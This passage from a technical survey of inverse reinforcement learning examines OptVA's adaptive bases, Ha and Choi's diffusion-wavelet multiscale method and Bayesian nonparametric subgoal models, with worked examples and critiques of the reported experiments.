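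Dvijotham and Todorov showed that maximum-entropy IRL solves the same inverse problem in the special case of uniform passive dynamics. Maximum-entropy IRL and their own OptQ both fit the cost directly and have to solve the forward problem at every update. On a grid world, both methods gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. With basis functions the results generally differ, because writing v as a weighted sum of features does not make the cost q a weighted sum of features. A designer who wants a cost made of readable features can fit v first and then regress the cost computed from v on those features.

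### OptVA: adapting the bases

OptVA extends OptV to continuous states by writing v(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), with

fᵢ(x) = exp(θᵢ·s(x)) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·s(x)).

Here s(x) contains the number 1, the coordinates of x, and all products of two coordinates. Each numerator is a Gaussian bump, and θᵢ sets its centre, width and tilt. Dividing by the sum makes the fᵢ add up to 1 everywhere, so v is a weighted average of the wᵢ, much as in a tree with soft splits. In two dimensions s(x) has six entries, so ten bases have 60 shape parameters and ten weights, compared with 4,900 values in a table for a 70 by 70 grid.

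The fit runs as follows.

1. Place the centres by K-means clustering, which assigns each data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
2. Set the initial shapes. For each bump, find the nearest other bumps, compute the covariance of their centres, and scale it by a constant. Bumps start out narrow where centres are crowded and wide where they are sparse.
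3. Hold the shapes fixed and fit the weights. This inner problem is convex and converges quickly.
4. Adjust all the θᵢ by gradient descent on the likelihood that step 3 achieved. Because the weights are already optimal, small changes in them have no first-order effect, so the gradient needs only the direct effect of θ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, refitting the weights whenever the shapes change, and finally compute the cost from v.

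Dvijotham and Todorov start with K-means because an optimal controller often visits the good parts of the state space, where the value function should have the highest resolution. They add that step 4 is not convex, so it depends on a good starting point. Adapting bases is much easier in the inverse problem because the demonstrations can supply this starting point, while a forward solver has no demonstrations.

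This argument has the same weakness as the visit-count argument. The likelihood involves v only at states the passive dynamics can reach in one step from a recorded state. Elsewhere, the Gaussian bumps extrapolate v. Far from all the centres, a single bump usually dominates the sum and makes v flat. For a task that ends at a goal, the formula gives q = 0 wherever v is flat. Zero is the lowest cost this class of problems allows, so a pit that the expert always avoided could be assigned zero cost. The fitted policy may still avoid the pit, since v can be high there, but a planner that receives only the cost would incur no penalty for being in it. An earlier version without bases, which Todorov tested on a car climbing a hill, is safer because it left the value blank in states with no data.

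OptVA also keeps the number of bases fixed. It redistributes detail but never adds any, so a true coarse-to-fine version would need a splitting step. The normalisation makes this step easy to design, because replacing a bump with two copies, each half as high and with the original weight, leaves v unchanged. The copies then need to be moved slightly apart, since identical bumps have identical gradients and would move together.

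### The pendulum experiments

Dvijotham and Todorov ran two tests on an inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity, with a time step of 0.1.

In the test of OptV, the pendulum had to reach a small region around the upright position at low speed. The state space was a 70 by 70 grid with one unknown value per grid state, and every method received the exact transition probabilities of the optimal policy. OptV's policy was indistinguishable from the optimum, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for a linear-programming method by Syed, Bowling and Schapire. OptV was also orders of magnitude faster.

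This result supports the solver but has no bearing on adaptation, since there were no bases to adapt and no sampling noise to smooth. The comparison also favours OptV because the expert was solving exactly the kind of problem that OptV assumes, while the other two methods had to choose from discretised actions (only ten for Abbeel and Ng's method) to limit the running time. Both of those methods recovered the expert's policy exactly on a grid world, so discretising the actions probably explains part of their losses on the pendulum.

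The grid world is a harder test of OptV's assumptions, because the expert there was solving an ordinary MDP. OptV's policy cost 6% more than the optimum on the size-9 grid and 0.3% more on the size-40 grid. However, the discount factor was 0.5, so a cost ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one, and long-term planning hardly mattered.

The evidence for adaptation comes from a continuous task in which a pendulum had to behave like a metronome. The cost was low at an angular velocity of 2.5 in either direction and rose with distance from those velocities. The pendulum lost all its speed when it hit a positional limit. The methods received 12,000 sampled transitions. OptV with a lookup table did poorly. With ten bases placed by K-means, the recovered value function only vaguely resembled the correct one. Adapting the bases made it quite accurate.

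The comparison before and after adaptation is fair because only the bases changed. But it covers only one two-dimensional task, and Dvijotham and Todorov report the results as pictures and rescaled curves. They measured the value function and the policy but not the recovered cost. They also didn't compare K-means with evenly spaced centres, so the case for starting with centres where the expert goes still rests on intuition.

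Beating the lookup table is weaker evidence for adaptation, because that table had no smoothing. If a state has no recorded arrivals but the policy predicts some, the likelihood pushes its value towards infinity. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, kept OptV's fixed grid and added a penalty on squared differences between neighbouring values, which leaves the problem convex. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the squared test error by 88.1%. They then applied the method to real worms on a temperature gradient and found that well-fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change. A model with both predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone. In two dimensions, a smoothed grid is therefore a serious competitor to moving bases, and fitting it can't get stuck in a local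 minimum.

OptVA's adapted features did worse in an outside test. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) compared OptVA with their own method, which fits the reward's shape only near the demonstrated paths. They planned with each recovered reward from 32 new starting positions. In a flat navigation task, the adapted value features generalised poorly to regions without demonstrations, and on a two-link robot arm, with four state dimensions, they did not generalise meaningfully. Levine and Koltun's linear version had an advantage here, because its 25 evenly spaced Gaussian features suited a true reward made of Gaussian peaks and pits. But a designer can often guess good reward features, and Levine and Koltun argue that good value features are hard to construct and don't transfer to other domains. Dvijotham and Todorov had already answered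 a similar objection by arguing that a method that solves the forward problem needs value or policy features as well as cost features. That reply applies to most earlier methods, but not to Levine and Koltun's, which doesn't solve the full forward problem.

### How value errors grow in the recovered cost

A good value function doesn't guarantee a good cost. In continuous time, q(x) is a cost per unit of time, and one step of length h costs h·q(x). Leaving out the average-cost constant, the formula becomes

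q(x) = (1/h) · { v(x) + log E[ exp(−v(x′)) ] },

where the expectation is over the passive dynamics. Suppose the fitted value function is wrong by at most d everywhere.

1. The first term in the braces is wrong by at most d.
2. Each exp(−v(x′)) is wrong by a factor between e^(−d) and e^d, so their average is too, and its logarithm is wrong by at most d.
3. The braces are therefore wrong by at most 2d, and the cost rate by at most 2d/h.

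At h = 0.1 the bound is 20d, so a value error of 0.05 can produce a cost error of 1. If the average cost is unknown, it adds another error that is the same in every state.

To reach the bound, v has to be too high by d at one state and too low by d at all the states that can follow it. An error that is the same everywhere cancels. The cost error depends on how much the error in v changes within one step, and so on the width of the bases. For example, with h = 0.1, unit-strength noise and no drift in the controlled state, a small error of d·sin(x/ℓ) in one dimension gives a cost error of about 1.8d for ℓ = 0.5 and 5.5d for ℓ = 0.25. Narrower bases can represent a more detailed value function, but they also allow the errors that damage the cost most. A lookup table is worse still, since neighbouring entries can be wrong in opposite directions.

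A longer time step h reduces the amplification. Dvijotham and Todorov found that a larger h usually works better for a given number of samples and basis functions, although the discrete model matches the continuous problem only as h goes to zero.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical version of this cancellation. Their method infers a distribution over Q, the value of taking a given action in a given state, and computes rewards from it. With one sampled next state s′, the variance of the reward is

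Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V(s′)) + γ² Var(V(s′)).

If both values have a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.99, the reward's standard deviation is 1.41 when their errors are independent but only 0.45 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. A method that reports uncertainty about the reward therefore has to track the correlation between value errors.

The amplification also matters when the result is reused under different dynamics. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a value function learned under one set of dynamics may not suit another, whereas a reward can carry over. OptV supplies a cost that could be reused this way, but it is the method's least accurate output.

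Researchers still fit values before rewards, though recent methods no longer move a small set of bases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the expert's policy and then solves a linear equation for the reward and value together. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits neural networks to values and then computes reward targets from those values, clipping and normalising the targets to stabilise training. Across six tasks, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the best competing method. Training was typically two to three times as fast as the fastest baseline. Performance fell with fewer demonstrations.

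### Restrictions

OptVA requires the passive dynamics p, which appear in both the likelihood and the cost formula. If the floor slopes and the model omits the slope, the robot's downhill drift will be mistaken for a preference. One can estimate p from data. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* tested this kind of control on a mobile robot with a learned model. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a worm tends to keep moving as before, with Gaussian noise, and chose the amount of noise by cross-validation.

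Noise and control must also act in the same directions. In continuous time, the class consists of systems of the form

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω),

where a(x) is the drift, u the control, ω random noise and σ its strength. The matrix B multiplies both u and the noise. A robot whose motors push only forwards and backwards therefore can't have wheels that slip sideways. Todorov considers this a more significant limitation than the form of the control cost, which in continuous time is the familiar squared effort, ‖u‖²/(2σ²). That expression also ties the cost of control to the noise, so halving σ makes the same effort four times as expensive. Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, accept a similar restriction but fit the weights of fixed cost features, which means solving a control problem again after every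 fit. They describe their results as preliminary.

Step 4 can stop in a local minimum, and convexity in the weights doesn't help if the bumps are in the wrong places. Running the fit from several K-means starts and comparing held-out likelihoods is a sensible precaution. Fixed features avoid the problem, and *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023) assumes the designer supplies them. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016) uses the same likelihood as OptV but computes its bases from the dynamics. Gaussian-process methods also put their reference points on the demonstrations, but they model the reward itself.

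Both the integral and the bumps scale poorly with dimension. Dvijotham and Todorov approximate the expectation of exp(−v) with a grid of points around the average next state. With ten points per axis, that is 100 points for a pendulum and a trillion for a six-joint arm, which has 12 state dimensions. The noise acts only through the arm's six motors, so the grid could cover just those six directions, but it would still need a million points, far too many to evaluate for every transition at every update. They suggest cubature formulas, which approximate Gaussian integrals with a few well-chosen points, but did not test them. The number of shape parameters per bump also grows, from 6 in two dimensions to 91 in twelve, and the demonstrations have to determine all of them.

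## Solving at several scales with diffusion wavelets

OptVA has no coarse stage, since its number of bumps is fixed. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, by Jung-Su Ha and Han-Lim Choi, keeps OptV's likelihood but replaces the bumps with a ready-made hierarchy of functions, from very broad to very narrow. It is about as literally coarse-to-fine as any IRL solver. It fits the value function with a few broad functions, starts a finer fit from the result, and then adds narrow functions where the demonstrations are dense. Like OptVA, it refines only the value function.

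### Building the hierarchy

Suppose two robots start a few centimetres apart in the same room and drift at random. The probabilities of finding each robot in a given spot are clearly different after one step but almost identical after a few hundred. Many steps of random motion smooth out the differences between nearby starting points, and a few functions are enough to describe the variation that remains.

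Coifman and Maggioni (2006), in *Diffusion wavelets*, turned this observation into a construction. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities for the uncontrolled motion, and fix a small precision ε. The space V_j contains the functions that are still larger than ε after 2^j − 1 steps of T. More steps leave fewer functions, so the spaces are nested:

V₀ ⊇ V₁ ⊇ V₂ ⊇ …

Each V_j has a basis of scaling functions, Φ_j, which are mostly smooth bumps that widen as j increases. The detail lost between V_j and V_{j+1} forms another space, W_j, whose basis functions are the wavelets Ψ_j. A wavelet is positive in one place and negative next to it, so it represents a local difference. The scaling functions at level l and the wavelets from levels 0 to l − 1 together form an orthonormal basis of n functions, where n is the number of states, so they can represent any function on the states.

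Maggioni and Mahadevan (2006), in *A Multiscale Framework for Markov Decision Processes using Diffusion Wavelets*, give an example with four states in a row, a, b, c and d. States a and b are like one small room, and c and d like another, with a narrow door between them. At each step, an agent moves between a and b, or between c and d, with probability 0.2, crosses between b and c with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays put.

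Some patterns, such as (1, −1, −1, 1), keep their shape under T and only shrink. One step gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 at a and 0.2 × 1 − 0.75 − 0.05 = −0.6 at b, so the whole pattern shrinks to 0.6 of its size. Any function on the four states is a sum of four such patterns.

| Pattern over a, b, c, d | Factor per step | After 31 steps | After 63 steps | After 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
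| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.78, −0.78, −1) | 0.956 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.6 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
| (0.78, −1, 1, −0.78) | 0.544 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |

With Maggioni and Mahadevan's precision of 10⁻¹⁰, all four patterns remain at level 5 (31 steps), two remain at level 6 (63 steps), and only the flat one remains at level 10. With a precision of 0.01, the number of patterns drops to two at level 4 and to only the flat one at level 7.

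The two patterns that remain at level 6 can be combined into two bumps, (0.75, 0.66, 0.05, −0.04) and its mirror image, one for each room. The two patterns that disappear can be combined into two wavelets, one for the difference between a and b and one for the difference between c and d. If the value function is (0, 1, 5, 6), the best approximation from the two bumps alone is (0.17, 0.79, 5.21, 5.83), which nearly preserves the difference between the rooms but shrinks the difference inside each.

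On a large problem, the algorithm avoids computing the shrinking patterns. It applies T to a spike at every state and orthonormalises the n overlapping bumps that result, dropping any bump that the others reproduce to within ε. It then writes T² in terms of the remaining functions and repeats the process with T², T⁴ and so on. Each level doubles the time scale and usually works on a smaller matrix.

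### From coarse fit to policy

The IRL method has six steps.

1. Sample n states and compute the passive transition matrix P, using a Gaussian around the point that the uncontrolled robot would reach in one time step h.
2. Build the hierarchy from P.
3. Pick a coarse level j, write the value function as v = Φ_j w_j, and find the weights w_j that minimise

   L(w_j) = aᵀΦ_j w_j + bᵀ log( P exp(−Φ_j w_j) ).

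   Here a and b are OptV's counts of arrivals and departures, and the exponential and logarithm apply to each entry separately. The problem is still convex.
4. Rewrite the solution in terms of the next finer functions and use it to start the fit there. V_j lies inside V_{j−1}, so the finer fit begins with the same value function and the same likelihood. Continue down to some affordable level l.
5. Give each remaining wavelet ψ the score

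   s(ψ) = Σ b(x) |ψ(x)|,

   which measures how much it overlaps with the demonstrations. Add the wavelets with the highest scores and refit.
6. Compute the cost and policy from v. To steer a real robot, find its expected position y after a short time τ under the fitted policy, apply the control that takes its average position there, and recompute before τ is up. For a robot at x on an open floor without drift, that control is simply the constant velocity (y − x)/τ.

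The first step can go wrong if the samples cluster along the demonstrated paths. The model's uncontrolled robot will then tend to drift towards those paths, and the fit will attribute part of the expert's preference to chance. A companion paper on planning, *Multiscale Abstraction, Planning and Control using Diffusion Wavelets* (Ha and Choi, 2016), corrects for this by dividing each transition probability by the local density of samples. The IRL version omits this correction, which does little harm when the samples are evenly spread.

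Compression also reduces computation less in IRL than in planning. With a known cost, the equation for the desirability z is linear, so a planner can shrink the whole problem to a small matrix. The exponential in the IRL likelihood prevents this because it depends on the value at individual states, so every evaluation still uses the original states. Compression instead reduces the work of solving for the weights. With 25 weights instead of 2,500, the linear solve in a standard second-order update takes about a millionth of the arithmetic.

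### What the overlap score selects

The score in step 5 is effectively a visitation count. If 50 recorded transitions start in each of a and b and five in each of c and d, the wavelet comparing a with b scores 70.9 and the other scores 11.4. These scores would not change if a and b had equal values, even though the first wavelet would then add nothing.

A better score would need hardly any extra computation. The gradient can shortlist wavelets just as it shortlists splits of a cell. For a wavelet that is not yet in the model, the slope of the likelihood with respect to its weight has size

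|Σ ψ(x) [a(x) − m(x)]|,

where m(x) is the number of arrivals that the fitted policy predicts. Nobody seems to have tried this ranking with diffusion wavelets.

A wavelet's score also depends on its width. A wavelet of unit size spread evenly over 100 states has entries of 0.1 in absolute value, which sum to 10, while one spread over four states has entries of 0.5, which sum to 2. Where visits are even, the broader wavelet therefore scores five times as high, so the method tends to add broad detail first. This is a sensible default, but it delays small features such as a puddle.

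### The 25 rooms

Ha and Choi tested the method on a robot moving through 25 square rooms. The rooms formed five groups of five, and the groups were arranged in the same shape as the rooms within each group. The robot controlled its velocity, and white noise disturbed it. The time step was 0.1, and they sampled 100 positions per room, for a total of 2,500 states.

At level 3, where one step of the compressed chain stands for about eight original steps, 421 functions recovered the value and cost "quite exactly", in the paper's words. At level 8, where one step stands for about 256 original steps, only 25 functions remained, and the solution contained some error but still showed which groups of rooms the expert preferred.

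They describe the level-3 functions as roughly standing for single rooms and the level-8 functions for groups of five. The counts don't quite fit this description: level 3 has 421 functions, about 17 per room, and level 8 has 25, or five per group. This is probably because Coifman and Maggioni's procedure adds functions in layers, so a single level contains functions of several widths, some of which oscillate. A designer who picks a level by looking at a few bump-shaped functions may therefore misjudge how much detail it holds.

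The level at which a function appears also depends on the time step. In the planning paper, which uses the same rooms with a step of 0.01, the functions for rooms and groups appear at levels 8 and 12.

The demonstration is promising, but it tests only the easier part of the problem. The transition data came from the exact visiting frequencies of the optimal policy, equivalent to an infinite number of demonstrations. With such data, a plain table with one value per state would recover the value function exactly, apart from a constant, so the coarse fits could only do worse. The test therefore measures how much accuracy compression loses. It doesn't show whether compression reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which is the main reason to want it in IRL. It also has no unvisited rooms, where a real data set would cause the most trouble.

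The reporting also has gaps. The paper plots the error of the value function at each level but shows the costs only as maps, although an error in the value can become up to 20 times larger in the cost at this time step. It omits the computing times for lack of space and says that computing time falls as the number of functions rises, which is surely backwards. It also describes the 421 functions as being out of 3,000, but 2,500 states can support at most 2,500 functions. Most importantly, the text reports no separate result for adding wavelets. The published evidence therefore covers only choosing one resolution everywhere, and the adaptive step is untested in IRL.

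The planning paper fills some of this gap for the forward problem. Its planner scores wavelets based on where the current plan is likely to take the robot over the next several steps, and chooses them again as the robot moves. When the robot was in a corner room, adding wavelets greatly reduced the value error in a room on the way to the goal. Ha and Choi also found that the solver converged much faster when it started from the coarser solution. An IRL method could score wavelets on the fitted policy's predicted visits as well as the expert's.

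### What the hierarchy costs

According to Coifman and Maggioni, building the hierarchy for n states takes up to order n³ operations in general. If the motion is local and its patterns die away quickly, it can take only order n log² n. For 2,500 states, ignoring constant factors, these come to about 16 billion and 320,000 operations. Maggioni and Mahadevan timed the construction in a two-room environment with 320 to 1,040 sampled states. They judged the resulting solver competitive with standard ones, but called the comparison qualitative because much of their code was not optimised.

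One hierarchy can serve many tasks because it depends only on the dynamics and the layout. A laboratory fitting rewards to 50 people in the same building would build it once. If someone closes a door, the transition probabilities change and the laboratory has to rebuild the hierarchy.

The samples still have to cover the space before any compression begins, so the curse of dimensionality remains. Splitting the dynamics into independent parts, where possible, avoids some of it. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), Ha and Choi built one hierarchy for each horizontal direction, from 200 grid points of position and velocity, and multiplied the functions together. This is justified only if the uncontrolled motion in one direction does not affect the other. There were 40,000 combinations at the finest level and 1,444 at level 4. The coarse policy made detours but still flew the drone well.

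### Do the scales of drifting match the scales of wanting?

Diffusion functions have an advantage over grid cells near thin walls because they follow the robot's uncontrolled motion. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close on a map but far apart for a drifting robot, so a diffusion function stops at the wall, while a square cell may straddle it.

A puddle in an open room, by contrast, does not affect P, because a drifting robot crosses it as if it were dry. The hierarchy therefore adds no finer functions around it. The four-state chain shows how large the resulting error can be. If the value function is (0, 6, 6, 0), the best approximation from the two coarse bumps is 3 everywhere, because the difference between the states by the door and those at the ends lies entirely in the detail that the hierarchy discards first.

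One can bound the mismatch. In this class of problems, the desirability z equals e^(−hq) Pz, apart from a constant factor. Substituting the equation into itself t times gives

v(x) = −log (Pᵗz)(x) + r(x),

where r varies by at most t·h·(q_max − q_min) over the whole space. The first term comes from a function that t steps of drifting have smoothed, and r is whatever detail the cost can add in that time. If costs range over one unit and h = 0.1, r can vary by 0.7 at level 3, where t = 7, and by 25.5 at level 8, where t = 255. The bound is a worst case, but it suggests limiting the starting level when costs vary strongly.

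Even if r is small, the match is imperfect. The smoothing argument applies to z, but the IRL fit represents v, the negative logarithm of z, so that the fit stays convex. Also, if the floor slopes, the hierarchy is built from the transpose of P, which carries probability forward in time, while Pᵗz averages z over future states. P and its transpose give the same functions when the uncontrolled motion is symmetric, as it nearly is in the 25 rooms, but not in general.

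Building the reward into the basis would address the puddle. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such a basis for linearly solvable MDPs, the matrix

Z = [ diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P ]⁻¹,

where r is the reward, λ a scale factor and P the transition matrix of a default policy. IRL doesn't know r at the start. It could fit a reward, rebuild the basis from it and fit again, but every round would pay the construction cost, and an early mistake in the reward would distort the next basis. Maggioni and Mahadevan similarly suggest rebuilding diffusion wavelets from the current policy, as an extension of their work.

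Applying the method to ordinary MDPs raises another difficulty. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) shows that a basis built from the random walk over states can represent the value of a state but fail to represent the value of an action there. The basis is suited to the average over all actions, and a single action may move a function outside its span. In the four-state chain, moving right from a leads to b, in the same room, while moving right from b leads through the door. The value of "move right" therefore changes sharply between a and b, which the two coarse bumps cannot represent. Building the basis over state–action pairs solves this but requires a larger matrix. Ha and Choi avoid the problem because the policy in a linearly solvable MDP can be computed from state values alone.

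### What convergence theory adds

The nearest theory comes from forward reinforcement learning. Li and Zhu (2019), in *On Convergence Rate of Adaptive Multiscale Value Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, approximate a value function on the unit cube with classical wavelets instead of diffusion wavelets. Their method repeatedly divides the cube into smaller pieces, halving along every axis each time, and keeps every piece whose wavelet coefficient is at least η, along with the larger pieces that contain it. If N is the number of pieces in the tree, d the dimension and s the smoothness of the function, the error is at most a constant times N^(−s/d). With s close to 1, halving the error takes about four times as many pieces in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four.

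This rate does not show that adaptation helps. Li and Zhu's smoothness condition limits the total detail at each scale, so dropping all detail below some scale gives a uniform grid with the same rate. They also conclude that smoother wavelets would not improve the rate, but this depends on their defining smoothness through the wavelets' own coefficients. With the piecewise-constant wavelets they use, even a straight slope satisfies the condition only for s below 1.

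Adaptation is most useful for functions that are smooth except at a few edges, and Maggioni and Mahadevan also give such functions as a reason for using wavelets. Suppose a function on a square takes one value inside a puddle and another outside. Halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as many cells on a uniform grid, but four times as many on a tree that refines only along the puddle's edge.

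Both calculations assume access to the function's true coefficients. Li and Zhu's algorithm has to use learned weights, and their theorem does not cover the learning error. In their tests, the algorithm clearly beat a fixed grid at balancing a pole on a cart, but an older method that splits cells adaptively did nearly as well. On a two-link swinging arm, it learned faster than the older method. The agent observed its rewards in both tasks. An IRL guarantee would also have to cover sampling error in the demonstrations and the growth of value errors in the recovered cost. No such guarantee exists for diffusion wavelets.

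Adding wavelets always improves the best possible approximation, but the learning error can outweigh that gain and make the learned policy worse. On a chain of 50 states, Maggioni and Mahadevan's learner chose the wrong action in 2.4 states on average with nine diffusion-wavelet functions, 4.6 with 13 and 8.2 with 19. They called the result puzzling and did not explain it. Elsewhere they note that too many functions seem to require many more training samples, which may be the reason.

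## Letting the data set the number of components

Maggioni and Mahadevan had to choose how many wavelet functions to give their learner, and it made more mistakes when they gave it more. A nonparametric model treats the number of components as unknown. Its prior allows any number but makes large numbers unlikely, and the data then update these probabilities.

Methods define a component differently. In Bayesian nonparametric IRL, it is a group of observations with its own simple reward, so the method divides the demonstrations rather than the state space. A later version links nearby states and divides the state space. Choi and Kim's method builds a list of reward features whose number is not known in advance. Gaussian processes have no components. They represent the reward as a smooth function, and the data determine how quickly it can vary.

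### The Chinese restaurant process

Suppose we sort observations into K groups and have no reason to favour any group in advance. A standard prior for this, a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with total weight η, gives observation i a probability of

(n_j + η/K) / (i − 1 + η)

of joining group j, where n_j is how many of the i − 1 earlier observations are in that group.

As K grows without limit, the term η/K vanishes, and the probability of joining an occupied group becomes n_j/(i − 1 + η). These probabilities sum to (i − 1)/(i − 1 + η) over all occupied groups, which leaves a probability of η/(i − 1 + η) for starting a new group. This is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each customer either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one.

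The probability of a grouping does not depend on the order in which the observations arrive, a property called exchangeability. The expected number of groups grows roughly as η log N for N observations. With η = 1, the expected number is 2.3 for five observations and 7.5 for 1,000.

### Subgoals and the sampling step

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses this prior to divide a recording into groups of observations with different aims. Each observation is a state and the action taken there. Each group has a subgoal g, a single state with a positive reward, and the reward is zero everywhere else. A demonstrator heading for g takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a;g)), where Q* is the largest total discounted reward the demonstrator can collect after taking a in s, and α expresses how competent we assume the demonstrator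 to be.

The algorithm uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Each sweep has two steps.

1. Redraw the subgoal of each group. The probability of g is proportional to its prior probability times the product of P(a_i|s_i,g) over the observations in the group. (Michini and How print a sum here, but the actions are independent once the subgoal is known, so their probabilities multiply.)
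2. Redraw the group of each observation, treating it as the last to arrive. An existing group has weight n_j · P(a_i|s_i,g_j), where n_j leaves out the observation itself. A new group has weight η · P(a_i|s_i,g), with g drawn from the prior.

We can work through the second step by hand for a robot in a corridor whose two ends are the only candidate subgoals, each with prior probability 0.5. The robot moves towards its current subgoal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. With η = 1, a new group has weight 0.5, averaged over the two ends. We record three moves to the right and two to the left, and add them one at a time.

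| Observation | Weight of group A | Weight of group B | Weight of a new group | Likeliest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | none yet | none yet | 0.5 | starts A (100%) |
| 2, right | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | none yet | 0.5 | joins A (64%) |
| 3, right | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | none yet | 0.5 | joins A (78%) |
| 4, left | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | none yet | 0.5 | starts B (63%) |
| 5, left | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 | joins B (53%) |

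The table is for the case where A's subgoal is the right end and B's is the left end. The sampler draws each result with probability proportional to its weight, so a single sweep could easily end differently. Later sweeps revisit every choice, and the groupings that appear most often are the most probable ones.

The larger a group is, the more likely the sampler is to treat an odd move as a slip. If one move to the left follows 30 to the right, group A has weight 30 × 0.1 = 3, and the chance that the sampler treats the odd move as a slip is 86%. That chance drops to 38% if we raise η to 10, or if we keep η at 1 but assume the robot moves in the intended direction 99% of the time. The number of groups therefore depends on these two settings as well as on the data.

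Michini and How limit the candidate subgoals to states that the demonstrator visited. The algorithm can then solve the forward problem once for each candidate before sampling starts, instead of once per reward update. On a 20 by 20 grid, this preparation took 15.3 seconds and each later sweep took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per iteration for three single-reward methods. The advantage disappears with long recordings because they contain many visited states, each of which needs its own forward solution.

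In the most informative test, the demonstrator visited a series of subgoals and returned to the start. The single-reward methods never converged on a good policy, because no fixed reward over positions explains travelling in a loop. The subgoal method found all four subgoals. However, its subgoals can only attract, not repel, so if the robot in the six-metre room detours around a puddle, the method can explain the detour only by placing a subgoal beside the water.

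### Continuous states and real robots

The original algorithm needs a finite list of states and an optimal value function for every candidate. Michini, How and Cutler (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, removed both requirements. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, a doctoral thesis, explains the change. In place of Q*, the method asks what a simple controller would do if it were heading for g, and compares that with what the demonstrator did:

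P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(−α‖a − a_c(s,g)‖²),

where a_c is the controller's action. The controller can be as crude as "move straight towards g".

Michini tested this on a quadrotor. Even a simplified two-dimensional model has six state variables, and a modest grid over one square metre would need more than 10 billion states. A person carried a switched-off quadrotor around a square by hand while cameras tracked it. The sampler found four subgoals, one at each corner, in about three seconds, and a real quadrotor then flew through them as waypoints. For a flip demonstrated by hand, the sampler found one subgoal at the bottom and another at the top, where the quadrotor is upside down.

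The subgoals now depend on both the demonstrator and the controller. A controller that moves in straight lines cannot go around an obstacle, so every detour adds subgoals that a planner that accounted for the obstacle would not need.

When no suitable controller exists, Michini uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Each subgoal becomes a smooth bump of reward centred on a demonstrated state, and the method drops candidates too close to an existing subgoal. A second set of Gaussian processes approximates the value functions, using the demonstrated states as reference points, so the computation is concentrated where the demonstrator went. This version needs a model of the dynamics but no grid.

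The test used a radio-controlled car whose state had four variables: forward velocity, sideways velocity, turning rate and wheel speed. The state did not include position, so each subgoal was a way of moving rather than a place. The method found six subgoals from 30 seconds of demonstrated driving: stopped, straight ahead, left turn, right turn, and a drifting turn in each direction. The car then carried out three of these manoeuvres by itself, and its paths closely matched the demonstrated ones. With ten more demonstrations of the same length, the number of subgoals did not rise much above six.

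These experiments used η = 0.001. At 100 observations per second, the recording has 3,000 observations, and the expected number of groups under the prior alone is 1.01. The other five groups must therefore come from the likelihood, which fits Michini's finding that the results were not very sensitive to η.

The results were sensitive to α. In a recording with right turns of three different radii, the method found one subgoal when α was below 10, about three when it was between 10 and 60, and more above 60. Raising α makes the method treat smaller variations in the turns as intended rather than as clumsiness. Michini points out that no analytical rule can choose α. The designer no longer sets the number of components directly, but still controls the resolution by choosing α.

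### Sharing subgoals between nearby states

Exchangeability simplifies sampling, but it also means the prior does not depend on where or when an observation occurred. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in a state with no data, the original model can only weight the subgoals by how many observations each one has. If 60% of the observations belong to the left door, it predicts a 60% chance of heading for the left door from any such state in the building.

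The replacement is a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process. Each state i links either to another state j, with probability proportional to f(d_ij), or to itself, with probability proportional to a constant ν. The function f decreases with the distance d_ij, which is the expected number of steps from i to j under the best policy for reaching j, so two points on either side of a wall count as far apart. States connected by a chain of links form a cell and share a subgoal.

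Nearby observations share a subgoal only if the data allow it. When a new link would join cells A and B, the sampler multiplies f(d_ij) by

L(A ∪ B) / (L(A) · L(B)),

where L(C) is the probability of all the demonstrated actions in cell C, averaged over its possible subgoals. In the corridor, suppose the three moves to the right happened in one cell and the two to the left in another. Then L is 0.365 for the first, 0.41 for the second and 0.004 for both together. The ratio is 0.027, so the sampler is very unlikely to merge them. For two cells with two moves and one move, all to the right, the ratio is 1.78, which favours merging.

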